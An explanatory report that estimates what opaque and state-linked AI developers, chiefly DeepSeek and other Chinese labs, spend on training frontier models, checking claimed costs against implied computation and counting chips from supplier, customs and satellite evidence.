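# Estimating what opaque and state-linked developers spend on training frontier AI and making it safe

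## What the cost of a frontier model includes, and why some developers' costs are hard to see

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Building one takes large numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and expensive researchers, and most of the companies and institutes that do it disclose little about what they spend. A developer may publish no accounts, or only a single favourable figure. It may also get chips, staff or money from a parent company or a government, in which case part of the cost is recorded in another organisation's accounts. Analysts, journalists and officials therefore estimate the cost from chip counts, hardware prices, technical papers and any accounts they can find. They find it harder to estimate safety spending, which is the money, computing and staff time a developer uses to find, reduce or monitor harmful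 model behaviour and misuse.

Much of the disagreement over training costs comes from people counting different things. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* compares a cost of $6 million for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with $60 million for Meta's Llama and billions for OpenAI's models. The $6 million is the assumed cost of renting chips for one training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. OpenAI's billions cover research on many models.

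Figures for DeepSeek alone vary just as widely. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives $5.576 million for the V3 run. In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) relays reports that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and 11 billion yuan (roughly $1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. These figures can all be true because the first covers one training run, the second covers a stock of hardware that DeepSeek shares with a hedge fund, and the last two cover purchases and rents in particular years.

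### Four scopes of cost

Such figures can be sorted into four scopes, each containing the one before it. The table uses OpenAI in 2024 as an example because estimates or accounts exist for every scope. The two smaller figures come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing and finances of AI. The two larger figures come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron), a report on leaked audited documents that the Financial Times also checked.

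| Scope | What it counts | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The computation that produces the released model, including post-training (tuning the model after it has learned from a mass of text) | about $0.5 billion, for all released models |
| Research compute | Final training runs plus experiments, failed runs and the generation of synthetic data | about $5 billion |
| Development cost | Research compute plus staff, data and other costs of creating models | about $7.8 billion |
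| Whole-company spending | Development cost plus service to users, marketing and administration | about $12.5 billion |

The widest figure is about 25 times the narrowest, but the sources don't match the rows exactly. The half billion covers models that OpenAI released over about a year, so no single model's final training cost that much. The $7.8 billion is the research and development line in OpenAI's accounts, which may define the category differently from this report, for instance by including some product engineering. OpenAI owned hardly any AI computing hardware in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so its cloud bills can be treated as its total spending on AI computing.

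Staff make up most of the gap between research compute and development cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a 2024 study, broke down the development cost of several models and attributed 29% to 49% of the total to research staff, including their shares in the company. Hardware made up 47% to 64% and energy only 2% to 6%. An estimate based only on chips and electricity will probably miss a third or more of the development cost.

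Whole-company spending is the easiest figure to find in accounts but the worst for comparing models. It grows with the number of users, so a company with a popular product looks expensive even if its models were cheap to make. According to figures Epoch AI assembled from press reports, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion of its $9.7 billion in 2025 on inference, which means running finished models for customers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, spent $9 million of $312 million on inference in the first half of that year.

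### Units of computing and terms of accounting

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The H800 chip, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export rules, can perform at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second in a common 16-bit number format. Training never reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the share of this peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main part of training on H800s.

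A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s uses about 180,000 GPU-hours in 3.7 days. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) would need about 1.1 million GPU-hours, or 23 days on that cluster. If the chips rent for $2 an hour, the run costs $2.2 million. At 15% utilisation, the same run costs $3.7 million, so an outsider who knows the exact FLOP but not the utilisation can still misjudge the cost by a wide margin.

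The conversion to dollars is fairly simple when a developer rents its computing hardware, but less so when it buys. Capital expenditure is what a company spends on lasting assets such as servers and buildings, and operating cost is what it spends to run them, including electricity and repairs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion of capital expenditure and $0.9 billion a year of operating cost, so its owner has paid out $38.9 billion by the end of the first year. Amortisation spreads the purchase price over the period in which the owner uses the equipment. If that period is five years, for simplicity, the purchase adds $7.6 billion to each year's cost, and the first year's cost comes to $8.5 billion. A model that used a tenth of the site for that year would account for $850 million of it.

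*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that pricing training runs at cloud rental rates gave estimates about twice as high, on average, as amortising the hardware and adding the cost of electricity. According to the paper, the rental method is likely to overstate the cost because most large developers own their chips or have private rental deals.

A developer's cash spending can differ widely from its booked costs, as DeepSeek's reported finances for 2026 show. Over seven months, it put about 11 billion yuan into infrastructure but had a net loss of only around 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that cites the technology publication The Information. The loss and revenue imply booked costs of roughly 1.2 billion yuan, unless large gains elsewhere offset higher costs. If so, most of the 11 billion must have gone into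 assets or advance payments that will be booked as costs in later years. 凤凰网科技 rightly warns against reading the infrastructure figure as a loss.

### Opacity and links to the state

An opaque developer, as the term is used here, publishes no audited or itemised costs, whatever its country or owner. A state-linked developer is one that a state funds, directs, supplies with computing or partly owns. A company can be either without being the other, though commentary on Chinese AI often treats secrecy and state backing as the same thing.

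MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents give separate figures for research computing, staff and service to users. OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through a leak. In June, Garfinkle (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* that the expenses and losses of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, remained unknown. Epoch AI's breakdown for Anthropic rests on press reports of the company's own projections near the end of 2025. Two small Chinese companies had therefore told the public more about their computing costs than the two best-known American laboratories had. Listed companies do not always disclose what a model cost, however. Alphabet, Google's parent, publishes audited accounts that do not show the cost of a Gemini model.

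Different kinds of state links distort cost figures in different ways. One kind is a shareholding, in which the state supplies capital and owns part of the developer. China's national AI fund joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June 2026, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek to raise fresh capital at US$74 billion valuation*. Before then, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, had largely financed the company through High-Flyer, his hedge fund, so the stake is not evidence that the state paid for DeepSeek's earlier models. Developers outside China also have state-backed shareholders. For example, MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI.

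Grants and direct budgets fund work without giving the funder a share in a company. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, and the institute does not need sales to cover its costs. Spending is even harder to see when developers use public computers. ETH Zurich and EPFL, two Swiss public universities, trained their open model Apertus on Alps, a supercomputer that belongs to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. GPU-hours on a public machine may have no market price, in which case anyone estimating the cost has to assign one.

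States are also customers. Epoch AI counts government and enterprise projects among the five ways China's six leading AI companies earn money. A sale to a government is the weakest kind of link, because a government that pays the market price is not subsidising the developer. It does not by itself make a developer state-linked, but it matters for cost estimates when the contract also pays for development.

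Direction means that a state steers a developer's choices, whether or not it pays the developer. Business Today describes reported Chinese pressure to use domestic chips, including purchasing quotas and requirements to pair foreign hardware with local alternatives. Such pressure can raise a developer's costs, since moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting code and rebuilding tools. Some state support is not tied to any one company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI* points to government-supported efforts in energy and chipmaking, whose value to a given developer is hard to isolate.

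### Who gains from a low figure, and who from a high one

Nearly everyone who quotes a cost has some stake in whether it is high or low. A developer gains from a low figure when it is marketing its efficiency or wants to show that a chip shortage has not held it back, and from a high figure when it is asking investors for money. DeepSeek has had both motives. It advertised economical training in its V3 report, and a year and a half later it was raising billions to meet the rising costs of competition.

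Rivals with expensive models have good reason to emphasize what a low cost figure omits, because their customers and backers will ask why they should pay more. Chip sellers have even more at stake. TechSpot reported that Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day because of the belief that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a fraction of the usual resources. That gives Nvidia a reason to want frontier models to appear to need many chips. But Nvidia would also like to sell in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that DeepSeek models tuned for Huawei's chips would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States. That argument is stronger if Chinese models are cheap and capable.

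Investors in an expensive lab would like high costs to keep newcomers out, while investors in a cheap lab would like its low reported costs to be accurate.

Officials read the same numbers as evidence about export controls, the American restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. A low figure suits those who think the controls achieve little. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.788 million GPU-hours used for DeepSeek's V3 with the 30.84 million, on better chips, used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and concludes that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target. A high figure suits those who want to show that computing still matters. In *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen objected that DeepSeek's $5 million is not comparable with the hundreds of millions at American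 firms, because it leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments. Allen was right about the experiments but wrong that the figure also leaves out post-training, for which DeepSeek's report counts 5,000 GPU-hours. Officials in Beijing can have reason to prefer either figure, since a low cost suggests that the controls have failed and a high one strengthens the case for subsidising domestic chips.

None of this makes a given number false. Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported its training cost. Patel and colleagues call the $6 million figure wrong, but they object to its use as the cost of the whole model. They compare this to quoting one item from a bill of materials as the price of the product.

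### Why forecasters need the numbers

Forecasters want to know who can afford the next model, how fast spending is growing, and how far export controls bind. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the laboratories' profits, but expects that financing will not be the immediate limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Confusing a final training run with all research compute can make growth look like decline. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, in a period when OpenAI's research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a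 year. The effect of export controls is the hardest of the three to infer from spending. DeepSeek's spending of about $1.6 billion over seven months is small beside Anthropic's in a single quarter, but that could mean either that DeepSeek needs less computing or that it cannot buy the chips. Liang has blamed the chip bans and said that money was never the problem, though the $7.4 billion he raised in June 2026 casts doubt on that claim. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, finds Chinese laboratories working close to the frontier despite significant limits on computing. A developer without access to the best chips may also pay more for less computing, so spending alone cannot show whether it is efficient or short of chips.

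## Checking a claimed training cost against the computation it implies

The final training run is the narrowest of the four scopes of cost, and the only one that an outsider can check with simple arithmetic. A model's size and the amount of text it trains on roughly determine how many arithmetic operations the training requires, and a chip can perform only a limited number per hour. If a developer understates its GPU-hours by enough, the reported hours will be too few to train the model it describes.

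### From parameters and tokens to dollars

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, from which the model learns. During training each token first passes forward through the model, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic. Together they come to about six FLOP per parameter per token:

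training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few specialised blocks. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so counting all of them would overstate the computation by a factor of about 18.

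A second formula turns FLOP into money:

cost ≈ training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of FLOP that one chip completes in an hour, so dividing by it gives GPU-hours. If the developer has published its GPU-hours, an analyst can solve for utilisation and check whether it is believable. If it hasn't, the analyst has to assume ranges for both utilisation and price, which gives a range of possible costs rather than a test of the claimed one.

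### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An H800 at its full 16-bit speed would complete about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour, so the job would need about 923,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours, which implies that its chips ran at about 33% of their 16-bit peak. At the assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, those hours cost $5.576 million.

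The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training (in which the model learns from a large body of text), 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. The 14.8 trillion tokens belong to pre-training alone, so a stricter calculation using only those hours gives 35%. Pre-training would take 54 days on 2,048 chips, which also fits DeepSeek's stated duration of less than two months.

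Utilisation depends on which peak speed one divides by. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which is less precise than the usual 16-bit one and in theory twice as fast. Utilisation was only about 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak of nearly 2,000 trillion FLOP per second. DeepSeek kept some operations in more precise formats, including attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, so the real ceiling lies between the two peaks and neither percentage is exactly right. The 16-bit percentage is more convenient for comparing runs, but a developer that uses 8-bit arithmetic can reach a high value more easily.

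The 33% figure is near the top of the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for H800s. Another check is to compare it with two projects that publish far more about their training than most companies do. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the GPU-hours for Olmo 3.1, an American open model, and for the Swiss model Apertus. Both trained on chips with the same peak 16-bit throughput as the H800, and neither is a mixture of experts, so all their parameters are active.

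| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Reported GPU-hours | Implied share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.788 million | 33% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million | 30% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | about 1.376 million | 24% |

V3 comes out slightly ahead of both, about as one would expect from 8-bit arithmetic and a team that wrote its own training software. The main reason for doubt is the time the chips needed to exchange data. V3's experts sit on many servers, and without overlap between the two tasks, the chips would have spent roughly as long exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the tasks to overlap, and the technical report describes the method in enough detail for other engineers to judge it. DeepSeek also reported that it never had to roll the run back to an earlier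 state, and so lost no hours to repeated work.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result using formulas based on the model's internal dimensions. It predicts 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The agreement on FLOP is more independent than the agreement on hours. The two predictions together imply that each chip sustains about 320 trillion FLOP per second, again a third of the H800's peak, and anyone who assumes that utilisation will get hours close to DeepSeek's. The paper's dollar figure is only $2.9 million because it prices a GPU-hour at a little over a dollar.

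This test could have caught a claim that was far too low. If DeepSeek had announced a cost of $1 million at the same rental rate, the run would have had to finish in 500,000 GPU-hours, at 92% of even the 8-bit peak. Large training runs don't get near that. An exaggerated cost is much harder to catch. A claim of $20 million would imply utilisation of 9%, which bad software or a troubled run could explain.

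DeepSeek says in its technical report that the figure leaves out "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (Ablation experiments remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes.) Patel and colleagues describe the $6 million as the chip cost of pre-training alone, which is nearly right, since pre-training accounts for 96% of it. Because the $2 rent per GPU-hour is assumed, the check supports the number of GPU-hours more than the dollar figure.

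### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek's claimed cost for R1, its reasoning model, is lower still, at $294,000. The figure appeared in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper, and CTV News reported that the January version had not included it. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, DeepSeek trained the model over 80 hours on 512 H800s. But that is only 40,960 GPU-hours, which cost about $82,000 at $2 each, leaving more than $200,000 of the claimed cost unexplained.

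The version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that includes the supplementary material accounts for the missing costs and breaks down the total as follows:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

More than two thirds of the cost of R1 went on a different model, R1-Zero, which used the same 512 chips for about 198 hours. The hours and dollars are consistent, but the total covers more than "the final run" in the strict sense. The table also omits DeepSeek's earlier trial of the method on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, which used older A100 chips.

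The largest omission from R1's $294,000 is the cost of training V3's base model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they started from this model, which had finished pre-training but not post-training. As Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out, the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for that base. Using the unrounded V3 figure, the total is about $5.9 million, and R1 accounts for a twentieth of it. V3 also depended partly on R1, because DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 during post-training. The cost of training that teacher can't be in V3's 5,000 hours of post-training.

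The first formula is a poor guide to R1 because most of the work was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers to a question and training then makes the better answers more likely. Guo and colleagues report enough detail to calculate the maximum number of tokens for R1-Zero. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each. An answer could have at most 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached its limit, R1-Zero would have learned from about 211 billion tokens, and the formula would predict 40,000 GPU-hours at V3's utilisation of 33%. DeepSeek reported 101,000 GPU-hours, and the true gap must be larger because many answers were only hundreds or thousands of tokens long.

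In reinforcement learning, the formula counts the computation used to train a model on its answers but not the computation used to generate them. A model generates one token at a time, so chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. A few very long answers can also hold up a whole batch after the short ones have finished. To estimate the cost of reinforcement learning, an outsider therefore needs to know how many chips the developer used and for how long, not just the number of parameters and tokens.

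### Bounds for V4-Pro

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. The V3 report had a table of costs in its introduction, but the V4 report's introduction has none. Its account of pre-training gives learning rates and batch sizes but not GPU-hours or the type of chip. DeepSeek tested one piece of communication software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and reported speed-ups for running models, but that doesn't show which chips trained V4, so any estimate of the training cost has to assume the hardware.

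V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times as much as V3. Suppose that the chips were of the H800 class. At 35% utilisation the run needs 7.8 million GPU-hours, which cost about $12 million at $1.50 each. At 15% it needs 18.2 million, which cost about $54 million at $3 each. (The price of a GPU-hour is a subject of its own, and the next section takes it up.)

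The upper bound is more than four times the lower one, and this ratio would be the same for any model because it comes entirely from the assumptions about utilisation and price. For V3, the same assumptions give $4 million to $18 million, and DeepSeek's reported $5.3 million for pre-training is near the bottom of that range. At DeepSeek's $2 rental price, V4-Pro would cost between $16 million and $17 million if DeepSeek trained it as efficiently as V3. That is probably a better single estimate than the middle of V4-Pro's range, though it relies on DeepSeek's own account of V3.

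Neither bound is a hard limit. The lower bound assumes 35% efficiency, which is no more than DeepSeek seems to have achieved with V3 in 2024. If its engineers have since reached 45%, the bound drops to about $9 million. Other details would raise the estimate. The formula leaves out most of the arithmetic of attention, which grows with the length of the text, and DeepSeek trained V4 on stretches of up to a million tokens, though it began with 4,000 and designed the model to limit the computation attention needs. V4's training was also less smooth than V3's. When the error suddenly jumped, the system rolled back a little and switched to a more cautious mode that took about 20% longer. DeepSeek describes the overall overhead as negligible, so this alone would not change the estimate much.

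Post-training could matter more. For V3 it took 5,000 GPU-hours, too few to affect the total. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and tool use, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them. For agentic tasks, DeepSeek also built a system that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated software environments at once. These environments need ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so even a complete count of GPU-hours would miss part of the cost. The range of $12 million to $54 million therefore covers only pre-training, and the whole final training run cost more, by an amount that can't be determined from the published details.

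V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was pre-trained separately on 32 trillion tokens. Under the same assumptions, that run would have cost $3 million to $14 million, bringing the pre-training total for both models to between $15 million and $69 million.

### What other developers have claimed

The best-known training cost for a Chinese model outside DeepSeek is the $4.6 million reported in November 2025 for Kimi K2, made by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* traces the figure to the broadcaster CNBC, which cited an unnamed source. Within days, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that it "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify because much of it is research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

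Yang did not call the $4.6 million figure false, and it passes the check. K2 has about 32 billion active parameters. According to iTiger's *Yang Zhilin Responds*, an item in an investors' news feed and so a weak source, Moonshot trained it on H800s with 15.5 trillion tokens. At $2 an hour, $4.6 million buys 2.3 million GPU-hours, which implies utilisation of 36%. That is slightly higher than V3's and quite possible for a skilled team. But reports attached the figure both to K2 and to K2 Thinking, the reasoning model that Moonshot had just released. The sum would cover K2's pre-training, with no obvious money left for the reinforcement learning behind K2 Thinking.

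Moonshot has disclosed less about Kimi K3, released in July 2026. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an analysis on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, puts the model at 2.78 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active, and notes that Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips, the number of tokens, or the GPU-hours. It infers that Moonshot's resources resemble DeepSeek's, with thousands of chips of the H800's generation. If so, each trillion tokens cost between $0.75 million and $3.5 million. The table shows the implied cost if Moonshot used as many tokens as it did for K2, or as many as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro.

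| Pre-training run | FLOP | Cost at 15–35% utilisation and $1.50–$3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $3.6 million to $17 million |
| Kimi K3, if 15.5 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $12 million to $54 million |
| Kimi K3, if 33 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $25 million to $116 million |
| MiniMax-M1, continued pre-training only | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $2.5 million to $12 million |

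Without the token count, the upper bound for K3 is almost ten times the lower bound. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports Moonshot's claim of 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. That claim describes model quality for a given number of FLOP, so it does not justify dividing these costs by 2.5. A model with 104 billion active parameters needs about the same arithmetic per token however much it learns from that token.

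Like DeepSeek's figure for R1, MiniMax's figure for its M1 model covers only the last and cheapest part of the work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists $0.53 million for a reinforcement learning stage of about 258,000 GPU-hours, or about $2.05 per GPU-hour. The total matches 512 H800s running for three weeks, so the hours appear to have been calculated from the length of the run rather than taken from a log. Before this stage, MiniMax had continued the pre-training of an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens. For a model with 46 billion active parameters, that step would have cost roughly 5 to 22 times as much as the reinforcement learning, not counting the cost of training the existing model.

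The total number of parameters is not much use by itself. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which it previewed shortly after K3 appeared, has 2.4 trillion. The active share is 5.5% in V3, 3.7% in K3 and 3.1% in V4-Pro, which would suggest anywhere from about 70 billion to 130 billion active parameters for Alibaba's model, and the number of training tokens would still have to be estimated. Z.ai's listing documents give its total spending on research computing, which is an upper bound on the computing cost of any single model it trained within the period, but they do not divide the money among models.

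American companies have offered less to check. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of "foundational model training" far above $100 million, according to CTV News. OpenAI has not published the matching parameter or token counts, so outsiders can't begin to check the figure. It is also unclear whether Altman meant one run or all the work leading up to it. Patel and colleagues put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, also without the quantities needed to test the figure. By this standard, DeepSeek's claim about V3 is better supported than either, because DeepSeek published enough for outsiders to refute it if it were wrong.

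### Where the check fails

For V3, the tokens and the GPU-hours both come from DeepSeek. If it had used twice as many of each as it reported, the implied utilisation would still be 33%, but the real cost would be $11 million. The check would reveal under-reporting only if one number had been reduced without a matching reduction in the other. The $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 came from an unnamed source, and anyone who knew the model's parameter and token counts could have estimated roughly the same cost. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that the source had seen Moonshot's accounts.

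When a developer releases a model's weights, which are the values of its parameters, anyone can count them and see from the accompanying files how many experts each token uses. If DeepSeek had lied about V3's 37 billion active parameters, outsiders would soon have found out. But the weights do not show how many tokens the model was trained on. A developer that trained on much less text than it claimed would probably have a weaker model, and benchmarks might expose that. Benchmarks are less likely to expose a developer that used more text than it admitted, particularly if its model learned partly from another model's outputs.

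One way to fill the gap is the Chinchilla rule, a rule of thumb named after a model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022. Under this rule, a fixed budget of computation produces the best model when training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* applies it to V3's 671 billion total parameters and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the actual 14.8 trillion. For V4-Pro the rule gives 32 trillion, against a reported 33 trillion. For V4-Flash, however, it gives 5.7 trillion, while DeepSeek used 32 trillion, so the estimated cost would be too low by a factor of more than five. For Apertus the error is more than tenfold. Developers often train smaller models on far more tokens than the rule recommends because a small, well-trained model is cheaper to run. The rule can suggest a lower bound on tokens for a serious commercial model, but not an upper one.

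Published GPU-hours can also be hard to interpret on their own. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours for gpt-oss, an OpenAI open-weight model with about 5 billion active parameters, but gives no token count. At $2 an hour, the training would cost $4.2 million. Running the formula backwards at 15% to 35% utilisation gives between 37 trillion and 87 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek used for a model with ten times as many active parameters. OpenAI may have used that much text, spent much of the time on reinforcement learning, or had trouble keeping its chips busy with so small a model, and the GPU-hours alone are not enough to tell which.

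## Counting the chips and putting a price on them

The check on V3 covers one run on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek had many more and also needed chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Multiplying the number of chips a developer can use by the hours in a year and the hourly cost per chip gives an upper bound on its computing costs for that year. Opaque developers seldom publish their chip counts or hourly costs, so analysts estimate both from the records of suppliers, customs offices and data-centre operators.

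### Evidence of a hidden fleet

| Evidence | What goes in | What comes out | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier revenue and shipments | A chipmaker's sales, divided by the estimated price of each product | An upper bound on what any one customer bought from that supplier | Prices and product mix are partly guesses, and buyers resell chips |
| Customs records | Declared trade in chips and servers | A lower bound on a country's imports | Smugglers make false declarations, and trade codes mix AI servers with ordinary ones |
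| Tenders and orders | Quantities that buyers or sellers make public | A lower bound on a buyer's fleet | Private companies need not publish tenders, and some orders never arrive |
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | An upper bound on a site's power | Images do not show the type of chip or the tenant |
| Power capacity | Megawatts, divided by watts per chip | An upper bound on the chips at a site | The figure may include cooling, and the type of chip may be unknown |

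To count chips from supplier revenue, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's accounts, which show $102.3 billion from computing products in the fiscal year to January 2025. Nvidia does not consistently report revenue for each chip model, so Epoch AI divides the total using remarks in the company's earnings reports. This works best for a chip with only one market, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after American rules tightened in October 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values those imports at almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 per chip.

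Analysts often convert such counts into H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. (The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but has slower links to other chips.) The 1.5 million H20s equal about 224,000 H100-equivalents. This fairly measures their value for training but not for inference, where ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 because it moves data from memory so quickly.

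Huawei's sales figures are less informative, but analysts can look at components. Every Huawei Ascend AI chip needs stacks of fast memory, so the memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks this kind of constraint across chip designers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

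Customs records are most useful when two countries report different figures for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI finds the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide shipments that exporters in Malaysia must conceal. But trade statistics also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

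Trade data on individual companies can also offer clues. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* reports that Nvidia maintains the data centres are legitimate and says its staff have visited them. But inspections are not conclusive. Allen cites an investigation by The Information which found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

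Tenders help analysts count chips at universities, public computing centres and state-owned telecom companies, which often have to publish what they want to buy. Private companies such as DeepSeek don't have to, so analysts rely on market listings and leaked orders instead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but two brokers can easily advertise the same servers, and CNAS warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable.

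Satellite images show how much cooling equipment a data centre has, which limits how much power its chips can use. For a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) combines images with company statements and data on chip supply. It estimates 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That is about $38 million per megawatt, the same as Epoch AI's figure for a typical AI data centre. Epoch AI probably derived the capital cost from the power estimate, in which case it is not separate evidence of what Huawei's hardware costs.

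Images also miss sites that nobody has looked for. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) use Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and treat the Chinese totals as lower bounds, because those totals include only verified systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) places 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in China but notes that a system's location does not determine who uses it.

### From megawatts to chips

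Suppose a developer has 100 megawatts of power for computing equipment and uses only H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a common H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and other computing equipment, such as network switches, adds about 14%. The total is 1,453 watts per chip, so 100 megawatts can run about 68,800 chips.

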